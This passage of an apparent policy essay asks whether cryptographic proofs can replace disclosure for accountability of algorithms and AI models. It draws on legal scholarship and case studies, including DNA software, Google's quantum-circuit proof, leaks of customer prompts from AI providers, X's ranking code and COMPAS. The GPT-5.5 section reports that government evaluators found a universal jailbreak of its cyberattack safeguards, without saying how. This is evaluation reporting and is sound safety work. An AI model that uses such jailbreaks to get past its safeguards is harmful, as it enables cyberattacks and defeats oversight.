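Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November, less than eight weeks after the study's date. The finding about vendors still holds, because FlashProve is a prototype that no laboratory plans to deploy. The estimate of five to ten years now looks too long, because a system that can prove a token from a 400-billion-parameter model has most of the basic components. The remaining work is largely to handle longer outputs, reduce the cost and fit the proofs to the models that providers serve.

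Trusted hardware will probably still reach ordinary customers first. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Such services can keep public logs of their hardware reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check which software ran on a given day.

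## The legal and philosophical argument for verifiable claims over transparency

Legal scholars debated such checks years before anyone could prove that a large language model had produced a given reply. They were concerned about computer programs that approve loans, grant visas and choose taxpayers for audits. Many wanted operators to disclose how these programs work, while others argued that governments should ask for claims that outsiders can check.

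Their argument can be put as four premises:

1. Disclosing how a system works often doesn't let outsiders check whether it treated people properly.
2. The system's owner can often prove the relevant fact without disclosing the system.
3. Disclosure has costs, including lost privacy and rules that people learn to evade.
4. Overseers mainly want disclosure because it helps them check claims.

If all four premises are true, an overseer who gets a proof loses little by giving up the disclosure. No single author defends the whole argument, and the fourth premise is the most disputed.

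### Why publishing the code is not enough

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) defends the first two premises, arguing that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. If a program learned its rule from data, the code reveals the learning method but not the rule. If it also updates the rule after every decision, any disclosure is immediately out of date.

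Even readable code doesn't show that anyone used it. For example, the US Diversity Visa Lottery grants 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. A program puts the applicants in random order, and those near the top win. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from those who think they must have worked for the United States. Publishing the program wouldn't resolve these suspicions, because it gets its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can run it again and get the same result. If an applicant had a 1 percent chance of winning, an official could secretly run the genuine program until that applicant won, which would take about 100 runs on average, and announce only the last result.

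Kroll and colleagues want to guarantee *procedural regularity*, which means that the decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone, fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect, and can reproduce each decision. If a decision uses random numbers, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control them. They trace the principle to the constitutional right to due process, which requires general rules that don't single out individuals.

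In their version of the lottery, the State Department first publishes commitments to the program and to the applications. It might also commit to a secret number, say 58. A trusted outside organisation then draws a number in public, say 71. The two add up to 129, which leaves 29 after division by 100, and 29 becomes the seed for all the random choices. (A real seed would be much longer.) The department couldn't change its number after seeing the draw, and the organisation didn't know the department's number when it drew, so neither could steer the result. The department reveals the 58 and proves this statement:

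> The prover knows a program R and applications B such that Com(R) = a, Com(B) = b, and running R on B with the seed 29 produces the announced result.

The applications stay private, but the department can no longer repeat the selection until a favoured applicant wins. It could still add fake applicants, and Kroll and colleagues admit this is harder to rule out.

They also acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. Kim (2017) raises this objection to their argument in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. Bias often comes from wider social processes, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. An employer could reject everyone who has taken a long career break, apply the rule with perfect consistency, and turn away far more women than men. A proof that compared the rejection rates would reveal the disparity, but someone would have to request it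 in addition to the proof that the rule was applied consistently.

### Verification dilemmas

Most of the argument for the third premise comes from a 2022 article by Bamberger and colleagues. They use the term *verification dilemma* for a situation where someone must either reveal more than the fact in question or leave that fact unproved.

Their opening example is TargetSmart, a company that sells voter data to political campaigns. While negotiating with a possible investor, it handed over program code and information about its clients. According to TargetSmart's lawsuit, the investor represented its main competitor and leaked the material to it. A confidentiality agreement may let a company claim damages after a leak, but it can't undo the disclosure.

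Public bodies face similar choices. If a tax authority publishes its criteria for choosing audits, tax evaders learn what to avoid. If it keeps them secret, honest taxpayers can't tell whether it is singling out its political opponents.

### A DNA program in court

Bamberger and colleagues take their most detailed example from criminal law. In 2008, New York City's medical examiner began developing the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. A state commission approved it, and prosecutors began using its results in 2011. The medical examiner's office refused to show defence lawyers the source code or even let their experts test a working copy.

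In 2016, a federal judge ordered the office to reveal the code. A defence expert found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without notifying the user, and argued that someone must have added it after the tests used to approve the software. The function may have affected thousands of cases.

Bamberger and colleagues stress that the office had no good reason for secrecy, so it should simply have disclosed the code. But they use the case to show how a court could handle a similar program whose secrecy was justified:

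1. The regulator writes the approved program into a document, adds a letter stating that the program passed its tests, and signs the document digitally.
2. The prosecution runs the program on the DNA data D and gets the result T.
3. The prosecution gives the court T and a proof of the statement below.
4. The court and the defendant check the proof with their own software.

> The prover knows a document X and a signature S such that X contains the regulator's letter of approval, S is the regulator's valid signature on X, and the program in X turns D into T.

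If an employee changes the program after approval, the regulator's signature no longer matches it, and the prosecution can't produce a valid proof with the new version. Defendants would have had this protection from the first case instead of waiting five years for a court order.

However, the statement requires only that the regulator signed some document, so any program the regulator has ever approved would satisfy it. If the regulator approved an old version and later a corrected one, the prosecution could run both and present whichever result looked worse for the defendant. Adding the fingerprint of the current version to the statement would prevent this.

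A more serious problem arises if the function was already in the program when the regulator signed it. Suppose a program examines five places in the genome. At each, it calculates how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant's DNA is in the mixture than if it isn't. The ratios are 10, 10, 20, 5 and 0.01, and the program multiplies them:

> 10 · 10 · 20 · 5 · 0.01 = 100

If the program silently discards the last place, the result is 10,000, which makes the evidence appear 100 times stronger. The proof would still be valid, because the approved program did produce that number. The expert in the FST case found the hidden function by reading the code, and this kind of proof is meant to make reading the code unnecessary.

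### Trust and checkable claims

The fourth premise, that people want disclosure mainly to check claims, is older than the debate about algorithms. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill defended a related view in the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. O'Neill observed that institutions had become much more open, but the public didn't seem to trust them more. Openness reduces secrecy, but O'Neill argued that deception does more to damage trust, and an institution can publish a great deal and still deceive. People who expect everything they write to become public may also write less candidly. O'Neill wanted people to be able to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't.

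This supports a demand for checkable evidence. But O'Neill also thought that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, such as asking questions and testing the answers. A proof can settle one question very reliably, but it can't replace that kind of inquiry.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. They question whether anyone can open a "black box", and whether opening it would be enough to understand and govern the system. Their doubts support the first premise, but they are at least as serious a problem for proofs, because a user who has verified which weights produced a reply knows less about how the model works than a researcher who has studied those weights.

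*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls on AI developers to make *verifiable claims*, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. Developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they followed them. A promise to follow a specific protocol for handling data is much easier to test than a promise to act in society's interests. Verifiable claims could also reduce competitive pressure, because a company that can confirm its rivals are being careful has less reason to cut corners.

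Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims far more loosely than cryptographers do. Most of the claims they discuss could be shown to be likely but not certain. Zero-knowledge proofs aren't among their ten recommendations. Several of the ten would make developers more open, for example by having them share information about accidents or let outside auditors examine their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue for claims that people can check, but their report offers little support for replacing disclosure with such claims. They also concede that some important claims can't be verified and that public oversight will still be necessary.

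Proofs could sensibly form part of an *assurance case*, a documented argument that companies in the nuclear and aviation industries use to defend a broad claim, such as "this plant is safe". An assurance case divides the broad claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. For an AI model, a proof could settle one of the smaller claims, such as how many dangerous requests the model refused in a test. People could still dispute whether the smaller claims together show that the model is safe, but only if the developer disclosed the argument that connects them.

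### Structured transparency

Disclosure can be selective. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines *structured transparency* as the extent to which a system enforces rules about who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the total but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

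They divide the task into five parts. If an auditor wanted to check whether a lender treats two groups equally, the parts might look like this:

| Part | In the lender's audit |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The auditor's test runs on customers' records, but the auditor can't read them. |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out a customer's record from the result. |
| Input verification | A tax office's signature shows where the income figures came from. |
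| Output verification | A proof shows that the lender calculated the result as agreed. |
| Flow governance | The lender can't change the test without the regulator's consent. |

Zero-knowledge proofs mainly help with the two kinds of verification. They don't guarantee output privacy, because the proved result can itself reveal a secret. Suppose a lender proves that ten customers earn $500,000 in total, and later that nine of them earn $430,000. Each proof reveals only its total, but subtracting one from the other shows that the tenth customer earns $70,000. Bamberger and colleagues warn that this can happen when several checks use the same data. A regulator who keeps requesting proofs could eventually learn much of what they were supposed to hide.

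An inspector who sees all of a company's data could misuse it, so someone has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person. Trask and colleagues call this the *recursive oversight problem*. The approach reduces this problem because an inspector who receives only proved results has much less to misuse.

They also raise an objection to their own proposal, that such tools can enforce harmful arrangements as well as good ones. A company could analyse people's online activity without anyone reading the data, protect every individual record, and still use the results to manipulate its users. They therefore insist on asking whom an arrangement is ideal for.

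### The power to choose the statement

Whoever writes the statement to be proved largely decides what counts as compliance. This applies to a proposal by Bamberger and colleagues for the US tax agency, the IRS. In 2013, a government report revealed that the agency had used keywords such as "tea party" to select groups for closer scrutiny. Under the proposal, a review board would publish the test that a selection program must pass. The agency would keep the program secret, but each decision to audit would come with a proof that a certified program had made it.

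The outcome then depends on the board's test. Suppose the board forbids the names of political movements as keywords. The agency chooses "liberty" instead, which appears in 30 of 100 conservative applications and 3 of 100 progressive ones. The program passes, although it selects ten times as many conservative groups as progressive ones. If the board instead required similar selection rates for both groups on a sample of past applications, the program would fail. An agency allowed to write its own test would prefer the keyword test.

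Even people who don't want to cheat have to make such choices. Legislators often leave a law vague because they can't agree or can't foresee every case, but a program needs one exact meaning. Kroll and colleagues point out that the decision may fall to a software developer who has no expertise in the policy and doesn't answer to voters. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, boyd argues that people believe in fairness but can't define it, and that accountability has little chance unless they make clear what they want.

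Bamberger and colleagues reply that having to be exact is an advantage because it exposes hidden choices. In the FST case, the regulator apparently never specified which changes to the program required a new approval, so unidentified employees decided. To use a proof, the regulator would have had to specify those changes itself.

That is a good reply if a public body writes the statement and outsiders can read and criticise it, but it doesn't help much when a company chooses a convenient statement and advertises the result as "verified". A program also fixes one interpretation of the law for as long as it runs, so Kroll and colleagues suggest expiry dates that force a review. They also propose that lawmakers specify which properties a program must have, and that courts judge afterwards whether it met the law.

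### Questions that come up later

As the face-recognition example showed, a proof can establish only the claims that someone thought to check. Bamberger and colleagues accept this limitation and mention the loss of "serendipitous, unanticipated discoveries". They also describe proofs as "sticky", because people have to settle on a procedure in advance and may find it hard to correct. A rule against collecting data can also limit what people can discover later. A lender that never records race can't use it directly, but nobody can easily test whether the lender's decisions harm one racial group.

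*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss problems they could find with access to its weights and internal activations. With that access, they can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, study how the model produces it, and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. They also benefit from documents about how the developer built and tested the model. A proof could give the result of any one of these investigations, but an auditor usually needs the results of earlier ones to decide what to try next.

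Kroll and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a commitment preserves evidence for questions that arise later. Suppose a lender commits to its rule and to every application, and two years later a court suspects discrimination. The court can order the lender to open the commitments, and the lender can't substitute a less discriminatory rule. If the lender claims to have lost the necessary key, the court can assume the evidence would have hurt the lender's case, as US courts may when a party has deliberately destroyed electronic evidence.

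This combination is stronger than either method alone. Proofs can cover millions of routine decisions that no court has time to examine, and commitments ensure that any later disclosure is genuine. But the combination works only if someone has the legal power to demand disclosure and, for AI models, if the company keeps the weights and records for years.

### Reasons as well as correct results

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know why. A proof that the lender applied its usual rule confirms that the refusal wasn't a special case, but it doesn't explain the decision or give the applicant a chance to argue that the rule is bad.

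Proofs can help with explanations to some extent. Kroll and colleagues mention proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different. A lender could similarly prove what would have changed its decision:

> The prover knows a rule R such that Com(R) = c, R refuses this applicant with an income of $31,000, and R approves the same applicant with an income of $34,000.

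The applicant now has a useful explanation, and the lender can't make up a false one. But if thousands of applicants compared their explanations, they could reconstruct much of the secret rule. The proof also doesn't show why $34,000 is a reasonable requirement. The lender has to defend that in ordinary language, which means disclosing at least some of its reasoning.

In public decisions, citizens have a claim to take part in making the rules as well as to see them applied correctly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that technical methods of making algorithms transparent are essential but no substitute for transparency law. These methods don't extend the democratic participation that inspired the US Freedom of Information Act. In criminal justice especially, according to the essay, private vendors' assurances of fairness don't satisfy people who want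 a voice in the policy.

A proof can't meet this demand, and I see no technical change that would let it. A government could meet it separately by debating the rule in public before committing to it. That works for a visa lottery, whose rules are in a statute. It is harder for tax audits, where the details have to stay secret, and harder still for a language model, whose developers can't state its rule in words.

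### Experts and excuses

Hardly anyone can check the mathematics of a proof, so most people would have to trust experts. Kroll and colleagues expect software to shift part of the work of judging decisions from courts to technical specialists. They note that US courts took years to accept DNA testing, and mention concerns that judges now defer too much to some methods for analysing mixed DNA samples, the kind FST analysed. A proof could increase that deference. A judge who hears that the chance of a false proof is one in a billion might think the figure applies to the DNA result, when it applies only to whether the program ran correctly.

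Disclosure depends on experts too, because somebody has to read the code. In the FST case, the code was at first available only under a protective order, so few people could look for mistakes, whereas anyone can examine published checking software. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with air travel, where passengers rely on engineers, laws and institutions that they can't check themselves. The comparison suggests that relying on experts is acceptable if they are independent and others can challenge them. Real Life's *Odd Numbers* adds the fair warning that algorithms alone can't meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable.

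Organisations may also use proofs to justify secrecy they don't need. New York's medical examiner called FST "proprietary" for years, and a judge found that the office had no legitimate interest in hiding the code. If the office could have offered a valid proof, the judge might have been less willing to order disclosure. Bamberger and colleagues warn that convenience could also reduce disclosure. Redacting confidential passages in thousands of documents is slow, which encourages people to release more than they have to. If proofs make it easy to release a single fact, people may stop releasing anything else.

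Kroll and colleagues defend oversight with partial information by pointing to the courts, which regularly exclude evidence such as hearsay or sealed juvenile records. But a judge applies those rules, and the party that holds the evidence can't decide on its own to withhold it. The comparison therefore supports secrecy only if someone independent has approved it. Bamberger and colleagues similarly advise asking, before accepting a proof, what value there is in keeping the information secret and whether using the proof instead of full disclosure would prevent unexpected discoveries.

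Openness and verification can also work together. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for letting people download model weights while verifying the computing with chips that can report how they are being used.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The argument can support a strong or a weak thesis. The strong thesis is that verifiability can replace transparency, so a government that can get proofs no longer needs disclosure. The weak thesis is that a proof can replace disclosure for a specified claim, while overseers keep the right to demand disclosure for other purposes.

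| Premise | Needed for the weak thesis? | Needed for the strong thesis? |
|---|---|---|
| A precise statement captures the claim. | Yes, for the claim in question | Yes, for every claim that matters |
| Other evidence ties the committed data to the real case. | Yes | Yes, in every case |
| Someone independent of the prover approves the statement. | Yes | Yes, for every statement |
| The secret deserves protection. | Yes, or the owner could simply disclose it | No, because disclosure would add nothing |
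| Overseers know all their questions in advance. | No, if they can demand more later | Yes, unless the prover must answer every new question with a proof |
| Disclosure has no value except for checking claims. | No | Yes |

None of the works that favour verifiable claims argues that they can replace transparency entirely. Kroll and colleagues say that their methods can be used alongside transparency and auditing, and they rely on courts to open commitments when necessary. Bamberger and colleagues want officials to decide case by case. Brundage and colleagues say that some important claims can't be verified, and Trask and colleagues expect technical tools to need support from law and other institutions.

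The last premise in the table is the strong thesis's weakest point, because better cryptography can't make that premise true. People also use disclosure to find problems they hadn't suspected, understand decisions and argue about rules. They would still have these reasons to ask for disclosure even if every important claim about a system had a valid proof.

The weak thesis avoids that difficulty but depends heavily on who has power over the prover. A regulator gives up little by accepting a proof if it can decide what must be proved, reject unjustified secrecy and order the company to open a commitment. If it can do none of these things, it has to accept whatever the company chooses to prove.

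## Cases: what proof or disclosure would have shown

In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a scientific result while keeping the details secret. Nobody offered a proof in the other four cases below, so what a proof would have added there is partly guesswork.

### Google's quantum circuit

Google's Quantum AI group claimed to have found a much more efficient way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. It concluded that the first generation of such computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. The group and its collaborators from UC Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation kept the method secret and published a proof that they had it.

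The secret is a quantum circuit, a list of elementary operations that adds two points on an elliptic curve. Adding points is a critical step in Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer would use for the attack. Google proved roughly this statement:

> The prover knows a circuit K such that the hash of K is h, K gives the right answer for 9,024 random inputs, and K needs at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total.

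The number of qubits is the memory the circuit needs, and Toffoli gates are operations that are especially hard to carry out on quantum hardware. A second proof covered a circuit with more qubits (1,425) but fewer Toffoli gates (2.1 million). A circuit wrong for 1 percent of inputs would pass the correctness test with a probability of 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 10^39.

Anyone could check the proofs, and Google also published the program that tested the circuits. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, errors in that program made it possible to forge a valid proof of better figures than Google's. Google has repaired the program, and its scientific claims are unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google released the program with thorough documentation. If Google had kept the program secret too, the proofs would have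 looked just as convincing, and the errors might still be there.

With the repaired program, a proof can establish that Google has a circuit with these resource requirements. The nine-minute figure is a further estimate, because it depends on how fast future quantum computers run and how well they correct their errors. The proofs use Groth16, which relies on elliptic curves, so they would become worthless once somebody built the machine Google is warning about, though that doesn't matter while no such machine exists.

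Only disclosure would show how the circuit works, which other researchers need to know to improve on it or find out whether the same idea threatens other cryptography. Trail of Bits compares this with ordinary software flaws, where good practice is to publish the technical details 30 days after a fix is available, and concludes that proofs can't replace eventual disclosure. Thirty days would be far too short here because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, but the same reasoning supports disclosing the circuit later.

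Trail of Bits also couldn't judge whether Google was right to withhold the circuit. That depends on what the circuit contains, which a proof of the resources it uses doesn't reveal. An independent reviewer would have to examine the circuit in confidence.

### Promises not to keep prompts

Customers who rely on a provider's promise of zero data retention normally see only the promise and a setting that is supposed to enforce it.

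*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos found a way to test such promises from outside. Dragos planted a unique web link and credentials, such as working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, in each of two million prompts. These secrets appeared nowhere else, so if anyone used one, Dragos knew that someone had read the prompt.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that they got keys from requests that the provider had refused without running a model. The attackers were therefore probably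 copying requests as they arrived, before any retention setting could take effect.

Other leaks didn't require a break-in. Some sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest price, recorded their customers' prompts and tried the passwords they found. A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

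OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers. It also took 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for one model, off its list of those eligible for zero-retention requests. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that it removed some of these endpoints as a precaution, so the 125 aren't a count of broken promises.

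Dragos's test can expose a broken promise but can't confirm that a provider kept one. If nobody uses a planted key, the provider may have deleted the prompt or stored it where nobody has looked yet.

A proof of inference would not have settled the matter either, since it doesn't cover what else happens to the prompt. Kang's proofs that a program can't write to files do address that, but each covers the software on only one machine. Dragos traced about two thousand routes between customers and models, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. Every system on a route can read the whole prompt and reply, so a customer would need a proof from each one. Trusted hardware doesn't guarantee privacy either. Kang mentions an incident at the provider Phala in which an attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

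Customers also needed to know what had gone wrong, and only the companies could tell them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. From outside, this would be hard to distinguish from employees reading the prompts. In another case, the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contract forbidding it.

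But the disclosure was incomplete. Dragos didn't name the three breached providers, and by 1 December OpenRouter hadn't named the three it removed. OpenRouter says it notified all customers who might be affected, but someone choosing a provider today can't tell which companies to avoid.

### GPT-5.5's safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model yet on individual cyberattack tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI nevertheless released a version to the public in April 2026, relying on safeguards meant to block dangerous requests from everyone except users it had vetted.

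AISI also tested these safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards in general. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. AISI was unable to run the tests needed to verify this, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word. Members of the public could try to break the safeguards themselves, but OpenAI monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, which would probably cut a serious attempt short.

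A proof could have settled whether the final version resisted the attack that AISI had already found. AISI would commit to its attack prompts, and OpenAI would prove that the committed model and filters refused all of them. Matching fingerprints could then show that the public was using the same version. But OpenAI could pass this test with a filter that blocked only those exact prompts.

The public needed to know how hard it would be to find a *new* jailbreak, and experts have to find that out by trying. Suppose experts find one jailbreak every six hours on average, at random times, and OpenAI's fix changed nothing. A second six-hour test would still find no jailbreak about 37 percent of the time. To reduce this to 5 percent, the experts would need to test for about 18 hours. If the fix made jailbreaks take ten times as long to find, even an 18-hour test would find nothing about 74 percent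 of the time, so finding nothing would not rule out that a patient attacker could break the safeguards within days.

Disclosure could have shown how reliable OpenAI's assurance was. The assurance covered only jailbreaks that someone had found and that OpenAI had verified and considered severe. Records of the external tests would have shown how long the testers worked, what they tried and which of their discoveries OpenAI left out. With a description of the changes, AISI would have known where to look for remaining weaknesses. AISI could have read all this in confidence, since publishing it would also have helped attackers.

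Access to the final version mattered even more than documents, and AISI needed it in time to influence the release. But Transformer points out that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators like AISI, so even a proof that the safeguards had failed would have left the release decision to OpenAI.

### X's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that it said chose the posts in users' "For You" feeds. Outsiders could read the code but couldn't run the whole system, because the company left out the trained models and data.

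Readers still made several discoveries within days. Part of the code labelled posts according to whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used these labels only for statistics, and it removed them. Another part multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, by four when shown to their followers and by two when shown to anyone else. One reader pointed out that a group of accounts could reduce someone's reach by coordinating to block, mute and report them.

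The company also published its ranking formula, which predicted the probability of each possible reaction to a post and multiplied it by a weight. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the author then responded to 75, and a report to the moderators −369. Take a post with a 10 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 0.4 percent chance of a reply that the author responds to. These three reactions give it a score of

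> 0.10 · 0.5 + 0.02 · 13.5 + 0.004 · 75 = 0.62

If the model also predicts a 0.1 percent chance of a report, the post's score drops by 0.369, which is more than half its value. One report cancels out 738 likes. Probably no one would have thought to request a proof about that ratio.

The code Twitter published at the end of March 2023 couldn't show what the company actually ran. In February, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers were multiplying the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. The March code didn't show what ran in February, and the company could have changed the live system in April.

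X released the code for a new system in January 2026. A neural network based on the company's Grok model had replaced most of the hand-written rules, so readers could learn less from the code. The formula still combined predicted reactions, but this time X left out the weights for each reaction.

Publishing everything would not have been enough either. SpaceXAI, the system's developer, invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help release it. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) warns that releasing only the running model's weights could lead to fraud and would not even show which system the company had released.

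Tang contrasts AI models with operating systems, whose components normally have identifying hashes. A company's "4.5" today may be a different model from its "4.5" tomorrow. Tang therefore proposes making a hash part of every model's name and recording its safety tests inside trusted hardware. The company would also deposit an identical copy with a third party, to be revealed under conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models are at least as capable in every risky area. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

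For X, such proofs could settle whether the committed system had ranked a particular user's feed. They could also test the Platformer report:

> The prover knows weights W such that Com(W) = c, and the system with weights W gives this post the same score whichever account wrote it.

An honest feed would fail this test too, because there are good reasons to take a post's author into account. The statement would have to allow for ordinary differences between authors, such as how often the user replies to them, and somebody would have to decide which differences are ordinary. Reading the code is a good way to find out which differences the system uses.

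Tang's scheme allows both proof and disclosure. The company would commit to the model now, prove individual facts about it while secrecy is useful, and disclose it later. Google could do the same with its quantum circuit, since its proofs already contain the circuit's hash.

### COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in several US states have used its scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. Northpointe, the company that sold it, kept the formula secret. In a 2009 study, the company reported that the scores were about equally accurate for black and white men, at 67 and 69 percent, but it did not examine whether one group was more likely to be wrongly labelled as high-risk.

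In 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined exactly this for *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, then looked up who had been charged with new crimes in the following two years. They didn't have the formula and didn't need it. The results for black and white defendants were as follows, with medium and high scores counted together as "higher risk":

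| Outcome over two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new crime, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new crime, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New crime, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New crime, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among the people who weren't charged again, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of the black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of the white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher-risk. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, labelling 48 percent of those who were charged again as low-risk, compared with 28 percent of the black defendants who were charged again.

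If a regulator had required a proof that accuracy for the two groups differed by at most 5 percentage points, Northpointe could have produced one. On these figures, the scores were right for 64 percent of black and 67 percent of white defendants. The company could also have proved that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups, because 63 percent of the black and 59 percent of the white defendants with that label were charged again. Both proofs of fairness would have been valid even though the gap in false alarms was 21 points.

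A proof comparing false alarm rates for Black and white defendants would have exposed the gap, but nobody had asked for one. Northpointe hadn't claimed the rates were equal, so outsiders had no such claim to check. The journalists found the disparity because they could get the records and count the false alarms.

Northpointe replied that its scores were fair because they predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Statisticians and computer scientists then showed that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each group, 60 percent of the people labelled higher-risk reoffend, and 70 percent of the people who reoffend had that label. If 500 of 1,000 people in the first group reoffend, 350 of them had the label, as did 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 47 percent. If 400 of 1,000 people in the second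 group reoffend, 280 of them had the label, as did 187 of the 600 who don't, or 31 percent. The choice between the two standards became a public question only after ProPublica published its analysis.

Because ProPublica also released its data, others could check its work. The economist Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that it had applied the two-year limit incorrectly, which raised the measured rate of reoffending from about 36 to 45 percent. The correction hardly changed the false alarm rates. A proof that ProPublica had calculated its results correctly from its table would not have revealed the mistake, which was in how it had put the table together.

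A proof could still have helped individual defendants. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record whom a parole board refused to release after COMPAS gave him a high score. Rodríguez discovered that one answer on his questionnaire was wrong, but the formula was secret, so he couldn't show how much the error mattered. Northpointe could have kept its formula and proved a statement like this one, with invented scores:

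> The prover knows a formula R such that Com(R) = c, R gives the recorded answers a score of 8, and R gives the corrected answers a score of 5.

### What five cases can show

These five cases can't show how often disclosure is necessary, because each became known through a dispute, a failure or an unusual announcement. A proof that settles a question without dispute attracts little attention, as does published code in which nobody finds a problem. Even if the five cases had been a random sample and all had required some disclosure, the true share of cases requiring it could be as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

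These cases are also an easy test for the hypothetical proofs, because nobody had to build them, pay for them or fix their mistakes. Google's experience suggests that the fixes matter.

A few cases are enough to test a universal claim. According to the strong thesis, overseers who can get proofs no longer need disclosure. COMPAS is a counterexample, because two sensible proofs would have missed a disparity that public records revealed. Two other cases support the weak thesis. Google could give outsiders good reason to believe in a circuit they hadn't seen, and Rodríguez could have learned what he needed to know from a proof that didn't reveal the formula. But the weak thesis depends on someone being able to demand more when a proof isn't enough, and in April 2026 AISI couldn't make OpenAI wait for its tests.

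## Laws and agreements: which claims governments want checked

An overseer can demand more than a company offers only if a law or agreement gives it that power. The AI laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish or report information about themselves. None of the laws below requires a cryptographic proof, though some of the duties they impose would suit one.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

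Besides its duties for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chat services. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

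Developers must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give a shorter version to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for the summary asks larger companies to name the 10 percent of web domains that supplied the most scraped content. A developer that took text from 4 million domains would have to name 400,000 of them. Readers have to trust that the list is right, but a proof could support it:

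> The prover knows a dataset D such that Com(D) = d, and L lists the 10 percent of web domains that supplied the most content in D.

An author whose website is among the other 3.6 million learns nothing from the list. If the developer had also committed to a sorted list of all the domains, the developer could prove whether that site was included. Neither proof would show that the model was trained only on D, which would require a proof of training.

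The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens then took

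> 6 · 10^11 · 1.5 · 10^13 = 9 · 10^24

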